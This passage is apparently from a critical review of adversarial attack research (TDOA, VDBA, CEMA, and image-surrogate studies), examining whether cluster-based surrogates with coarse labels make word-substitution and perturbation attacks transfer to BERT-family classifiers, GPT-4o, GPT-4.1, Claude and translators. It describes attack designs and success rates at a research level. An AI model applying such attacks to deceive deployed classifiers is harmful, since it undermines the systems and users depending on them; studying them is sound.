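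The surrogate also gets very little training. Three passes over fifty texts in batches of 32 amount to six weight updates. The model card of one victim, Hugging Face's *Bert-Base-Uncased-Go-Emotion*, lists 169,208 training examples and 31,728 updates. A pretrained network may learn only a little in six updates. If the surrogate barely separates its clusters, the words selected with it may be close to arbitrary, and TDOA would then resemble ordinary synonym replacement.

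### Counting success when a text has several labels

Language models give one label in these tests, so the researchers measure the ordinary attack success rate. For victims that give several labels, they define the label-intersection attack success rate:

$$\text{LI-ASR} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|y_i^{ori} \cap y_i^{adv}|}{|y_i^{ori}|}$$

Here $y_i^{ori}$ is the victim's set of labels for text $i$ before the attack, $y_i^{adv}$ is the set afterwards, and the bars denote the number of labels in a set. The rate is the average share of original labels that disappear. If "joy, surprise, love" becomes "surprise, disappointment", one of the three original labels remains, so the text scores $1 - 1/3$, or 67%. If a second text keeps its only label, it scores 0, and the rate over the two texts is 33%.

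A few made-up cases show what the measure rewards:

| Labels before | Labels after | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Joy, surprise, love | Surprise, disappointment | 67% |
| Joy, surprise, love | Joy | 67% |
| Joy | Love | 100% |
| Joy | Joy, anger | 0% |

The second case scores as high as the first, although the victim model's output has only become less informative. The third counts as a complete success even though both labels are positive. This matters because the hypothesis predicts that a change in the coarse label causes the change in the fine one. Ozbulak and colleagues found that most transferred errors on photographs stayed within the same broad group. If emotion classifiers behave similarly, many of TDOA's successes may be changes like "joy" to "love", and neither measure would show this.

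Both measures compare the victim's output after the attack with its output before, not with the correct answer. An edit that corrects a mistake therefore counts as a success, and classifiers trained on GoEmotions make many mistakes. Demszky and colleagues' BERT model had an F1 score of 0.46 on the full set of labels. F1 penalizes both missed and false labels, and its maximum is 1. The score rose to 0.64 when they merged the labels into seven groups and to 0.69 with four. *Emo Pillars* (2025) lists newer models at 0.54 to 0.55 on the full set. All these scores are for Reddit comments, but Wang's team tested the victims on tweets and film reviews, which differ from the victims' training data.

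### Results against ten sets of victims and texts

The tweets come from the Emotion dataset, which has six emotion labels, and the film reviews come from SST5, which has five grades from "very negative" to "very positive". The three GoEmotions victims apply their own 28 labels to both. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, choose from each dataset's labels. The gap in granularity is wide for the GoEmotions victims, with 28 labels against three clusters, but narrow for the language models, with five or six labels. On film reviews, a change from "positive" to "very positive" counts as a successful attack.

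The table gives LI-ASR for the first six rows and ordinary success rates for the rest. The last column shows the best competing attack that also uses only the victim's final labels.

| Victim | Texts | TDOA, one candidate | TDOA, up to five | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Tweets | 42.3% | 67.3% | 24.9% |
| DistilBERT | Tweets | 52.9% | 76.3% | 24.9% |
| RoBERTa | Tweets | 41.6% | 66.2% | 28.2% |
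| BERT | Reviews | 32.1% | 50.8% | 19.8% |
| DistilBERT | Reviews | 46.1% | 69.7% | 24.5% |
| RoBERTa | Reviews | 29.3% | 43.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | Tweets | 40.8% | 63.7% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Tweets | 50.3% | 75.2% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o | Reviews | 32.0% | 56.1% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reviews | 50.8% | 80.7% | 66.8% |

Against the GoEmotions victims, a single TDOA candidate did better than all ten competitors, including five that use the victim's probabilities or gradients. Its narrowest lead over those five was one percentage point, on film reviews against RoBERTa. Part of the advantage probably comes from a mismatch between the competitors and the task. Wang's team point out that those attacks are designed to change one predicted label, whereas LI-ASR counts all the labels that disappear.

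Language models give only one label, so the mismatch disappears, and TDOA no longer leads when it uses a single candidate. CE Attack beat it in all four tests, though CE Attack needed 12 to 17 queries per text. TDOA's count of one query excludes the 50 used to label its training texts, but these add little for anyone attacking thousands of texts. With five candidates, TDOA came first in every test, though its margin against GPT-4o on reviews was only half a point. The comparison with GPT-4.1 may contain a copying mistake, because two of the weaker competitors have identical success rates, similarities and query counts on tweets and on reviews.

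On both sets of texts, TDOA reached its highest LI-ASR against DistilBERT. According to its model card, this victim, Hugging Face's *distilbert-base-uncased-go-emotions-student*, was trained on another model's predictions instead of human labels, and its makers expected it to perform worse than a fully supervised classifier. Six of the ten competing attacks also did best against DistilBERT on film reviews. The 52.9% at the top of the range may therefore be due as much to a weak victim as to a good surrogate.

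In the five-candidate results, an attack succeeds if any candidate works. If each candidate had an independent 40.8% chance against GPT-4o on tweets, at least one of the five would succeed on $1 - 0.592^5$, or 93%, of texts. The actual figure is 63.7%, so the candidates tend to succeed and fail on the same texts. Some texts seem to be easier to attack than others, whatever the wording.

Wang's team also attacked victims that assign a single label per text, using DistilBERT and RoBERTa models trained on the film reviews. With one candidate per text, the attack succeeded on 50.6% of texts against DistilBERT and 42.5% against RoBERTa. With up to five candidates, it succeeded on 82.7% and 76.8%. TextBugger, which uses the victim's gradients and probabilities, reached 79.1% and 69.1%. Clusters can evidently support a competitive attack on five sentiment grades too, although these comparisons again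 don't separate the effect of the clusters from that of the rest of TDOA.

They also extended the method to machine translation, which they treat as classification with an unlimited number of labels, one for each possible translation. With one candidate, the attack lowered BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, by 23 to 57%. A lower score does not always mean a mistake, because an accurate translation of an altered sentence can also overlap less with the original reference. The nesting argument hardly applies here, because nobody has sorted the translations into broad categories.

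### More clusters or larger edits?

Only one experiment in the paper varies the number of coarse labels. The researchers ran TDOA with two, three and four clusters and averaged the results over victims and texts. In a separate test, they kept three clusters but left out the farthest-cluster step. The table lists both sets of results in order of similarity.

| Version of the attack | Similarity to the original | LI-ASR, GoEmotions victims | Success rate, language models |
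|---|---|---|---|
| Three clusters, no farthest-cluster step | 0.978 | 33.81% | 37.05% |
| Two clusters | 0.976 | 35.84% | 38.03% |
| Three clusters | 0.970 | 40.71% | 43.47% |
| Four clusters | 0.947 | 46.56% | 50.40% |

(The 37.05% in the first row may be an average for tweets only, since the paper compares it with 45.53%, its average for tweets.)

Attacks succeed more often as the surrogate's labels become finer. This does not contradict the hypothesis, which is only that attacks built with coarse labels transfer. But the result gives an attacker no reason to prefer two clusters to four.

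Wang's team attribute the rise to the farthest-cluster step. With two clusters, the attack has little choice of direction, because the farthest cluster is usually the other one. With four, it can aim at the most distant of several, and the edited text moves further from the original meaning. The fall in similarity fits this account. Otherwise, we would expect the boundaries added by extra clusters to make the surrogate's label change after fewer substitutions, as it did in the square with four quadrants, and similarity to rise.

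Larger edits alone could produce the same rise. The average edit size, measured as one minus the similarity, more than doubled from 0.024 with two clusters to 0.053 with four. Larger edits probably change a text's labels more often, whichever cluster the attack targets. In all four rows of the table, lower similarity goes with higher success.

The success rate did not rise in proportion to the edit size. Going from two clusters to three added 0.006 to the edit size and 5.4 points to the success rate on language models, while going from three to four added 0.023 and only 6.9 points. The third cluster may have helped in some way other than by enlarging the edits. Another possible explanation is that small edits are enough for texts whose labels were uncertain, while the rest need much larger ones.

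At four clusters, the average similarity is 0.947, barely above the 0.94 at which TDOA stops. Many of those attacks must have come close to the limit or passed it, and some probably stopped there without changing the surrogate's label. Such texts can still count as successes against the victim, but they aren't cases where a change in the coarse label caused a change in the fine label.

Four clusters may also suit the data better than three for a reason unrelated to distance. Demszky and colleagues sort their labels into four groups (positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral), so four clusters might match the GoEmotions victims more closely. This explains the language model results less well, because those models used other labels and showed the same trend.

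The 10.7-point gain from two clusters to four could also be due to chance. When the researchers replaced k-means with two other clustering algorithms, LI-ASR on tweets ranged from 41.4 to 53.7%, a slightly wider spread than the gain. The gain is averaged over more tests, so it should be steadier, but repeated runs would be needed to show how much. To separate the two main explanations, an experimenter could give every attack the same edit size and vary only the number of clusters, or keep four clusters and target one of them at random.

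### Replacing the cluster surrogate

Another ablation seems to compare coarse surrogates with fine ones directly. Wang's team replaced the cluster surrogate with other multi-label models trained on GoEmotions for the GoEmotions victims, and with Anthropic's Claude for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The average LI-ASR fell by 26.15 points and the success rate on language models by 22.95 points, while similarity rose by about 0.01. Subtracting these drops from the averages above gives roughly 15% and 21%.

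The researchers conclude that the cluster surrogate is important to the attack, which is fair for their method as a whole. But this doesn't show that coarse labels give better transfer than fine ones, because the surrogates differ in much more than their labels.

The most important difference may be the source of the labels. The cluster surrogate is trained on texts labelled by the victim, so it carries some information about the victim's behavior, including its mistakes. The other GoEmotions models are not trained on the victim's labels. The cluster surrogate's 50 texts are also examples of the material under attack, while the replacements were trained on Reddit comments. In the earlier comparison of deepfake detectors, shared training data alone accounted for about 20 points, nearly as much as the whole drop here.

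The attack procedure also changes, because TDOA steers toward the farthest cluster and neither the emotion classifiers nor Claude has clusters. A surrogate with 28 labels also has more boundaries near any text, so its label may change after one or two substitutions and end the attack early. The higher similarity is consistent with this, so some of the lost success could reflect smaller edits.

To isolate the effect of label granularity, the researchers could have trained two copies of the same network on the same 50 texts, one with the victim's fine labels and the other with clusters made from them, and applied the same limit on edits to both. Even then, the amount of data per label would differ, with an average of about 17 texts for each of three clusters but fewer than two for each of 28 emotions. The cluster surrogate's examples might transfer better only because 50 texts are too few to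 learn 28 emotions. That would be a practical reason for an attacker with little data to use coarse labels, but it would not show that coarse labels lead to more transferable features.

### How often harmless rewording changes a label

Every success rate in the paper includes label changes that any rewording might have caused. Wang's team did not test synonyms chosen without guidance or have human judges check whether the edited texts kept their meaning. Other studies give an idea of how often labels change without an attack.

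In the closest comparison, Xie and Agrawal (2023), in *Emotion and Sentiment Guided Paraphrasing*, ran a GoEmotions classifier on more than 210,000 pairs of paraphrases. The classifier gave the two paraphrases different emotions in 6.3% of pairs from Wikipedia, 13.6% of pairs from news stories and 22.0% of pairs of Quora questions. In the Wikipedia and news pairs, about nine in ten of these changes were to or from "neutral". The rate could be higher for TDOA's texts, because tweets selected for their emotional content might well change more often than encyclopedia sentences.

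Sentiment classifiers with only a few labels are also unstable. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested three commercial services and two research models on tweets about airlines. Replacing neutral words with other neutral words, such as "that" with "when", changed the result in 9.4 to 16.2% of tests. Swapping two neighboring letters changed it in 3.8 to 10.4%.

How easily a paraphrase changes a classifier's label depends largely on how certain the classifier was. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) measured the effect of natural paraphrases on six classifiers that judge whether text is safe. When a classifier had confidently rated a text as safe, paraphrasing changed the label less than 1% of the time. When its score was in the middle of the scale, the label changed 24 to 83% of the time. The GoEmotions victim models have to choose among overlapping emotions and are often wrong,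 so many of their predictions are probably uncertain.

Language models can change their answers even when the text stays the same. *Eureka* (2024) found that GPT-4o gave different outcomes over three identical runs in 1.3 to 16.7% of cases, depending on the task. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) found accuracy differences of up to 15% between identical runs of models configured to be deterministic. Rewording the instructions can also change the answers. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), researchers had a language model judge whether work tasks were exposed to automation, then paraphrased the instructions in three ways. The new labels matched the old ones for only 84 to 89% of tasks.

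Accuracy figures can miss this kind of instability. *perturber* (2026) describes small edits to multiple-choice questions. One type of edit changed about fifty answers on each model but had almost no net effect on accuracy, because it corrected roughly as many answers as it made wrong. TDOA's success rates count changes in both directions.

None of these studies used the same texts and edits as Wang's team, so their rates cannot simply be subtracted from TDOA's. Still, a single TDOA candidate averages 41% against the GoEmotions victims and 43% against the language models, well above most rates for harmless rewording, so steering toward a cluster probably has some effect. The replacement surrogates average about 15% and 21%, no higher than ordinary paraphrasing might produce.

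The five-candidate results are harder to interpret. If a harmless rewording changed the label of 10% of texts, at least one of five independent rewordings would change it for 41% of texts. At 20%, the figure would be 67%, close to TDOA's average of 69% against the language models. Real rewordings of the same text are not independent, as TDOA's own candidates show, so the true figure would be lower. Measuring how much lower would require a control with five unsteered attempts.

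The paper also tests defenses. Warning the language models that a text might be adversarial lowered TDOA's success rate by 4 to 7 percentage points. Having GPT-4o paraphrase each text first worked better, reducing the average success rate to 26% for the GoEmotions victims and 32% for the language models. Wang's team take this as evidence that the attack remains effective against defended models. Here too, the attack may not have caused all of the remaining label changes, because paraphrasing could also alter the labels of clean texts.

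Fine labels also make it harder to tell which label changes are errors. One of Xie and Agrawal's paraphrase pairs replaces "angry" with "upset", and the classifier's label changes from "anger" to "disappointment". Both sentences report the same event and both emotions are negative, but the new label may well be right. Human raters often disagree about fine labels too. Three or more raters chose the same label for only 31% of the GoEmotions comments, most of which had three raters. The more finely a victim model divides emotions, the more often a synonym will change the correct label as well as the predicted one, and TDOA's success rate counts these cases as successes.

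## Text surrogates built from clusters without copying the victim's labels

TDOA's clusters came partly from the victim's labels, so its surrogate could learn some of the victim's behavior. Two papers from earlier in 2025 relied less on those labels. Wenqiang Wang and Xiaochun Cao worked on all three papers. The earlier experiments are relevant to a question TDOA leaves open, which is whether an attacker's coarse labels have to match the victim's categories or whether any sensible grouping of the inputs is enough.

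### Clusters made from the texts alone

*No Query, No Access* (May 2025) makes the stricter assumption that the attacker has the texts they want to alter but no answers from the victim and none of its training data. Li, Guo and Chen had already attacked image classifiers under similar restrictions in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (2020). In the 2025 paper's method, the Victim Data-based Adversarial Attack (VDBA), a public pretrained model converts each text into a vector, a clustering algorithm groups the vectors, and the surrogates learn to predict each text's group.

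This procedure does not steer the clusters toward the victim's categories. If one cluster is mostly positive and another mostly negative, that is because the pretrained model happens to place positive and negative texts apart.

A single surrogate is unreliable for texts near its decision boundary. As in the example of the square, an attack may cross the surrogate's boundary but not the victim's. VDBA therefore uses a hierarchy of surrogates, so that an attack depends less on any one surrogate's boundary. It also edits each text with several existing attack methods and chooses among the results by their effectiveness and similarity to the original.

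The researchers tested VDBA on the same kinds of tweets and film reviews as TDOA. They report a 52.08% improvement in success over earlier attacks without any queries, so an attack can evidently work without the victim's labels. Against language models, including Qwen2 and members of the GPT family, the highest success rate was 45.99%.

### One grouping for several tasks

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-task Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Model with Few-shot Queries*, instead use clusters to attack victim models that perform several tasks on the same text, such as grading its sentiment, naming its emotion and translating it into Chinese. Their attack, CEMA, replaces all of these tasks with one two-way classification.

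They explain the idea with pictures of birds and cats. A victim answers three questions about each picture: whether the animal is a mammal, whether it can fly and how many legs it has. They expect that an attacker who makes a bird-or-cat surrogate mistake a cat for something else will change the victim's answers too. The example works because whether the animal is a bird or a cat determines all three answers. Knowing which of two clusters a text belongs to can't determine which of six emotions a victim will choose. Like the nesting argument, this one also needs the victim to misread the edited input in the same way as the surrogate, but doesn't show that it will.

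Unlike VDBA, CEMA queries the victim, sending it 100 texts and collecting every output. The language model mT5 converts each text and its outputs into vectors, CEMA joins these vectors, and spectral clustering divides the results into two groups. The surrogate is then trained to predict the group from the text alone. The victim's labels influence the groups, but the surrogate is not trained to reproduce those labels.

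To attack a text, CEMA edits it with three existing methods, some of which alter characters and others words. It discards any version whose similarity to the original is below 0.8. It then tests the remaining versions on six surrogates, each trained on a random 80% of the 100 texts, and sends the victim only the version that fools the most surrogates. CEMA's success rates therefore don't benefit from repeated attempts, unlike TDOA's five-candidate results.

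### Success rates, edits and queries

The table shows the results on film reviews for four classifiers. Two choose among five grades of sentiment, and two among six emotions. The similarity figures are for CEMA and the best competing attack, in that order.

| Victim | CEMA | Best competitor | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, sentiment | 73.6% | 46.1% | 0.934, 0.936 |
| RoBERTa, sentiment | 75.7% | 41.5% | 0.927, 0.954 |
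| DistilBERT, emotion | 62.3% | 41.9% | 0.934, 0.968 |
| RoBERTa, emotion | 64.0% | 41.0% | 0.927, 0.986 |

On tweets, CEMA's success rate ranged from 59.6 to 80.8%, compared with 37.7 to 47.1% for the best competitors. The paper's tables are inconsistent about whether the 80.8% is for a sentiment classifier or an emotion classifier. The competitors made between 15,000 and 83,000 queries for each set of about 2,000 texts, while CEMA made 100, not counting the submission of the finished texts.

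CEMA mostly made larger edits than the best competitors, but edit size can't explain its whole lead. In the first row, the best competitor, HQA, had almost the same similarity as CEMA, but its success rate was 27 points lower. Another attack, BAE, edited the same reviews more heavily and succeeded only 42.7% of the time.

A more serious concern is that CEMA may have been compared with weakened versions of other attacks. In the main comparison, TextBugger succeeded on 30.4% of reviews against the DistilBERT sentiment classifier. It reached 79.1% in the TDOA paper against a DistilBERT model trained on the same reviews. An appendix to the CEMA paper also reports a 72.5% success rate for TextBugger on a subset of texts, close to CEMA's own result. Wang and colleagues limited the number of queries in the main comparison, which may account for much of the difference. *No Query, No Access* also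 reports a lead over earlier attacks, but it shares authors with the CEMA paper, so it isn't independent evidence.

CEMA also lowered the BLEU scores of translation systems, which measure overlap with a reference translation. It brought BLEU down to between 0.14 and 0.23 for two public models, while the best competing attacks brought it down to between 0.19 and 0.24. For the commercial services of Baidu and Alibaba, CEMA lowered BLEU to between 0.15 and 0.35. The clusters for those two services came only from texts and translations, because the services output no class labels.

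For language models, the researchers included a control that the TDOA paper lacks. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both models from 2024, to translate each text and choose its label. They then compared CEMA with deleting the last letter of 40% of the words at random:

| Victim | Texts | Random deletion | CEMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Tweets | 14.2% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4o | Reviews | 15.3% | 38.6% |
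| Claude 3.5 | Tweets | 17.7% | 36.8% |
| Claude 3.5 | Reviews | 16.3% | 37.1% |

Random deletion alone changed labels 40 to 48% as often as CEMA did. CEMA's lead of 18 to 23 percentage points over random deletion is better evidence for the attack than its raw success rates. But the clusters don't explain all of that lead, because random deletion lacks the surrogates' guidance and also makes a different type of edit. The researchers also did not report how similar the randomly damaged texts were to the originals. A control for the effect of the clusters would use CEMA's three editing methods without the surrogates.

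With a single candidate against GPT-4o, TDOA later did better than CEMA on tweets and worse on reviews.

### What the ensemble and the extra texts add

Wang and colleagues changed several parts of CEMA in turn. The next table shows the results averaged over eight tests (four classifiers on each of the two sets of texts). All versions use two clusters.

| Version of CEMA | Average success rate |
|---|---|
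| Standard: 100 texts, three attack methods | 67.7% |
| One attack method | 37.3% |
| K-means instead of spectral clustering | 65.2% |
| One-hot vectors instead of mT5 | About 67.7% |
| 100 texts from the other dataset | 54.2% |
| 10 texts | 43.1% |
| 50 texts | 60.2% |
| 1,000 texts | 76.9% |
| 2,000 texts | 80.7% |

The choice of attack methods matters most. With TextBugger alone, CEMA's average falls by about 30 points, to below the best competitor's average of 42.6% on the same tests. CEMA's entire lead therefore depends on having several edited versions to choose from. The test doesn't separate the value of the extra methods from that of the six surrogates used to choose among the versions, because with only one version there is no choice to make. A version that fools most of the surrogates may simply be the most heavily edited one.

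A stricter limit on edits reduced success. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.9 and doubled the number of attack methods to six, success against DistilBERT fell by 2.6 to 6.4 points. The additional methods should have increased success, so the stricter limit alone would probably have reduced it further.

The number of texts also has a large effect. Going from 10 to 100 texts adds about 25 points with the number of clusters unchanged. The 2,000-text result calls for some caution because the attacker's texts come from the same sets the attacker later attacks. The tweet set contains only 2,000 texts, so for that result the attacker has queried the victim on practically all of them.

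### More clusters, less transfer

Wang and colleagues also compared two, three and four clusters, and they report two averages for each measure. From two clusters to four, the attack's success rate fell from 58.8% to 46.2% in one average and from 64.6% to 52.1% in the other. BLEU rose from 0.16 to 0.41 and from 0.18 to 0.32, so the attack also damaged translations less. TDOA, by contrast, did better with more clusters.

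The researchers' argument for using two clusters doesn't explain why adversarial examples should transfer better with two. They argue that any three or four clusters would ultimately merge into two, one class and its complement, but any set of labels can be merged this way, including the victim's own.

Edit size could explain why the trends differ. TDOA aims at the farthest cluster, and its edits grew as the number of clusters rose. The attack methods that CEMA borrows usually stop once the surrogate's label changes. More clusters put more boundaries near each text, so these attacks may stop sooner and leave the text closer to the original. The higher BLEU scores fit this explanation, since a less altered sentence should produce a translation closer to the reference. But CEMA sets a minimum similarity without fixing the edit size, and the researchers did not report similarity for each number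 of clusters.

Using more clusters also leaves fewer texts in each. Four clusters made from 100 texts contain 25 each on average, the same as two clusters made from 50. With two clusters, halving the texts led to a 7.5-point drop, more than half of the roughly 12.5-point drop from two clusters to four. This comparison is rough because halving the texts reduces the total as well as the number per cluster. The baseline is also uncertain, because the two averages for two clusters have a mean of 61.7%, six points below the 67.7% for the standard version, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

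The comparison therefore doesn't establish that coarser labels by themselves improve transfer. An attacker with 100 texts who uses CEMA as designed should probably choose two clusters, but four might work better if the edits were equally large and each cluster had more texts.

### Does the grouping have to match the victim's?

A surrogate's labels need not match the victim's exactly. CEMA's largest test used the same two clusters to attack two sentiment classifiers, two emotion classifiers and two translators at once. Success rates against the classifiers ranged from 63 to 83%, even though two clusters cannot reproduce both five grades of sentiment and six emotions. The translators have no class labels to match.

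The attack can also work when the clusters come from a different kind of text. When the attacker built them from tweets and attacked film reviews, or the reverse, average success fell by 13.5 percentage points to 54.2%. One success rate fell much further, from 65.4% to 36.0%, so a poor match between the texts can make the attack much less effective.

Despite these results, the clusters could still loosely match the victims' labels. Sentiment grades and emotions both divide fairly well into positive and negative. If CEMA's clusters approximate that division, they are a coarse version of both label sets, and the nesting argument could apply to them. It could not apply if the clusters separate texts by length or topic instead. Wang and colleagues did not measure how closely the clusters followed sentiment. As with TDOA, the good results with one-hot vectors make a close match in meaning less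 likely.

The 10-text result suggests that the grouping may contribute rather little. Each judge is then trained on only eight texts, too few to learn much about sentiment, yet CEMA's average of 43.1% is about the same as the best competitors'. But success keeps rising with more texts, which would be surprising if the surrogates gave no useful guidance.

The most informative control would assign the same 100 texts to two groups at random, train the surrogates on those groups and keep the rest of the attack unchanged. If the success rate barely changed, the clusters would be contributing almost nothing. A second control could merge the victim's own labels into positive and negative. Comparing its success rate with that of the clusters would show how much an attacker gains from matching the victim's categories. Wang and colleagues ran neither test, so it is plausible but unproven that any sensible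 grouping works for text, and even a random one might do fairly well.

No independent group appears to have repeated either study. The closest 2026 work, *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues), uses ordinary classifiers for the same task as the victim as its surrogates, not clusters, and combines them with varying weights so that their edits differ. With up to ten attempts per text, it succeeded on 70.2% of short film reviews against BERT and 99.1% of longer ones. Two earlier attacks that also used ensembles of classifiers reached 19.1% and 38.0% on the short reviews. These success rates on short reviews differ by up to 51 points with no change in label granularity, so it is risky to credit CEMA's lead over other attacks to its coarse labels.

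## Image surrogates with 2, 14 and 25 classes against 1000-class models

The text attacks compared only two, three and four clusters, and the size of the edits probably changed with the number of clusters. In April 2025, Jalwana and colleagues tested a much wider range on images, with surrogates of 2, 14 or 25 classes and standard 1,000-class ImageNet models as victims. They concluded that more classes in the surrogate generally increase transfer, and that binary victims are inherently more robust than victims with many classes.

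### New images and 25 classes

To keep the surrogates' data separate from the victims', the researchers wrote a program that downloaded about two million pictures for ImageNet's class labels from sources such as Flickr and Google. For the experiments, they picked 25 classes of things often found outdoors and removed irrelevant pictures by hand, which cut the data by about a quarter. Each class had roughly 1,000 training images and 100 validation images.

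The researchers say the new images don't overlap with ImageNet, but they don't mention checking for duplicates. ImageNet's photographs also came from web searches, so the two collections probably look much alike and may share some pictures.

The first six classes on their list are trailer truck, tank, police van, military uniform, gorilla and koala, and they attacked only images from these six. The 14-class surrogates add aircraft carrier, assault rifle, cannon, submarine, warplane, German shepherd, ostrich and tiger cat. The 25-class surrogates add 11 more, including pet, food, bird, fledgling, water polo and ball game.

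This design adds classes without subdividing any, so "tank" is just as narrow a label with 25 classes as with 14. Some of the 11 added labels are broader than the earlier ones, and they overlap, since an ostrich is a bird and water polo is a ball game. The labels therefore become coarser on average. ImageNet has a matching label for each of the first 14 but for only one of the added 11, so the share of the surrogate's labels that the victim also has falls from 100% to 60%.

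Each binary surrogate separates one class from everything else, for example "tank" from "not a tank", so one of its labels is as narrow as the victim's and the other is very broad. The paper doesn't report which images were used for "everything else".

For an attack on photographs of tanks, though, a binary surrogate is a surprisingly good match. An untargeted attack succeeds when the victim no longer classifies the image as a tank, and the surrogate only distinguishes tanks from non-tanks. Every ImageNet label also falls within one of the surrogate's two classes, as the nesting argument requires. If nesting were enough, adversarial examples from binary surrogates should transfer well.

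### One generator for many images

The researchers did not compute a separate perturbation for each picture. They trained a generator, a network that turns random noise into a pattern that can be added to any picture. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, introduced the design. If $f(z)$ is the generator's output for the noise $z$, the perturbation is

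$$u = f(z) \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\epsilon}{\|f(z)\|}\right)$$

so the output shrinks whenever it exceeds the budget $\epsilon$. Training adjusts the generator until its patterns make the surrogate misclassify as many images as possible. With several surrogates, it combines their losses, which favors patterns that fool all of them.

The choice of networks strongly affects how well such patterns transfer. In the 2017 experiments, a pattern made on VGG-16 fooled the closely related VGG-19 on 89.6% of images but ResNet-152 on only 52.2%. A pattern made on ResNet-152 fooled VGG-16 on 31.9%. All these models had the same 1,000 labels.

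Jalwana and colleagues also found that the generator affects how well perturbations transfer. They tried the original design and a lighter one with about half as many parameters, each with either a single fixed noise image or fresh noise every time. Against the ImageNet victims, perturbations made on surrogates with the same binary labels lowered accuracy by 10.7 points with the original generator and fixed noise, and by 20.5 points with the lighter generator and fresh noise. They used fresh noise in all later tests.

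These tests have no reported budget $\epsilon$ and no control with random patterns of the same size. Some of the accuracy loss could therefore come from damage to the images that would hurt any classifier. If the budget was the same throughout, this damage would add a similar amount to the accuracy loss for every surrogate, so it would not explain differences between surrogates with different class counts.

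### What happened as the surrogates gained classes

The victims were ResNet-50, VGG-13 and MobileNet-V2, all trained on ImageNet. The table gives their average accuracy drop in percentage points. The surrogates in the last column were trained on the same data as the victims, with the same 1,000 labels.

| Surrogates | 2 classes | 14 classes | 25 classes | 1,000 classes, shared data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
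| One network | 20.51 | – | – | – |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121 | 22.98 | – | – | – |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 33.63 | 40.33 | 53.89 | 57.80 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | – | 54.71 | 57.13 | 67.50 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | – | 61.02 | 58.11 | 71.93 |

(The paper's own table lists the largest new surrogates as having 24 classes, but the text consistently gives 25.)

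With three surrogates, the drop grows by 6.7 points from 2 classes to 14 and by another 13.6 points from 14 to 25. This is the best evidence that more classes help the attacker. Only this row has results for all three class counts, so the comparison between binary and larger surrogates relies on one set of networks.

The results with four surrogates support the claim much less. Going from 14 classes to 25 adds 2.4 points for the ensemble with two VGG networks but subtracts 2.9 points for the ensemble with two ResNets. The most effective of the new surrogates had 14 classes. The researchers write that more classes "generally" increase transfer, which allows for exceptions, but they don't discuss this one.

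The two small changes could easily be noise. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so if the researchers tested on it, the six attacked classes provided only 300 images. In that case, a change of 2.4 points would be about seven images per victim, and 2.9 points would be about nine. The paper gives no results from repeated training runs.

Changing the ensemble can matter more than changing the number of classes. Adding ResNet-34 to the three 14-class surrogates raised the drop by 20.7 points, as much as going from 2 classes to 25 did with three surrogates. Adding it to the 25-class surrogates raised the drop by only 4.2 points. It is hard to see why one extra network should help five times as much with 14 classes as with 25. The 40.33 for three 14-class surrogates may be unusually low, which would exaggerate the 13.6-point rise from 14 classes to 25.

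*Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) provides some support for this suspicion. In its tests on image classifiers, attack success rose with the number of surrogates, but results for small ensembles varied widely depending on the models chosen. An ensemble of three or four models is small enough for this variation to matter.

The results suggest that 25-class surrogates have a real advantage over binary ones, since a 20-point gap is too large to be explained by a few images. They don't establish any advantage of 25 classes over 14.

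### More classes also meant more data

The binary surrogates may have transferred worse because they had less training, regardless of their labels. With about 1,000 training images per class, a 14-class surrogate had about 14,000 images and a 25-class surrogate about 25,000, while a binary surrogate had only about 2,000 if "everything else" counts as one class. Each surrogate could train for up to 100 passes through its data, so a larger dataset also allowed more weight updates.

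In face recognition research, the same pattern can easily support a different conclusion. *Query-Free Attacks on Industry-Grade Face Recognition Systems under Resource Constraints* (Tang, Wang and Zhang, 2018) trained surrogates to identify people, with each person as a class, and measured targeted attacks, in which the victim model must mistake one person for another. Transfer was 7.1% when the surrogate's dataset was about a hundred times smaller than the victim's, 14.5% when it was about ten times smaller, and 24.6% when it was the same size.

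Tang and colleagues attribute the increase to the amount of data. But each of their datasets had about six photographs per person, so the number of classes grew almost as fast as the number of images. Jalwana and colleagues saw transfer rise under similar conditions and attributed the rise to the number of classes. Neither experiment can show which explanation is right.

A later experiment in the 2025 paper gives slight evidence that the amount of data isn't the whole explanation. The researchers retrained binary surrogates on 100,000 extra images per class, which they made by blending existing pictures and labelled using the victim model. The average fooling rate improved by only about 3.5%. A better blending method achieved 5.1% with 10,000 images per class. If only the amount of data mattered, we might expect a larger improvement, especially since the victim's labels should also have helped.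 However, blends of existing photographs contain much less new information than the same number of new photographs would.

Which classes are added could matter as well. A binary surrogate trained on tanks only has to find something that separates tanks from the other images, which might be their tracks or just a muddy background. Once "cannon" and "assault rifle" are also labels, a military setting is no longer enough to identify a tank, and the network has to learn more about the tank itself. The 1,000-class victim has to make these distinctions too. Adding "food", "pet" and "ball game" requires few new distinctions among trucks, tanks and gorillas. This would explain why the last 11 classes made so little difference with four surrogates, but not why they made such a large difference with three.

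This resembles the researchers' conjecture that models with few classes learn uninteresting features. Part of their evidence is that average validation accuracy falls as classes are added, from 92% for the binary models to 85% for the 14-class models and 82% for the 25-class models. But accuracy normally falls when there are more wrong answers to choose from. Measured as a share of the distance from guessing to a perfect score, the averages are 85%, 84% and 81%, assuming the binary models were tested on equal numbers of images from each class. The models were about equally good at their respective tasks, and their accuracy alone is little evidence of which features they used.

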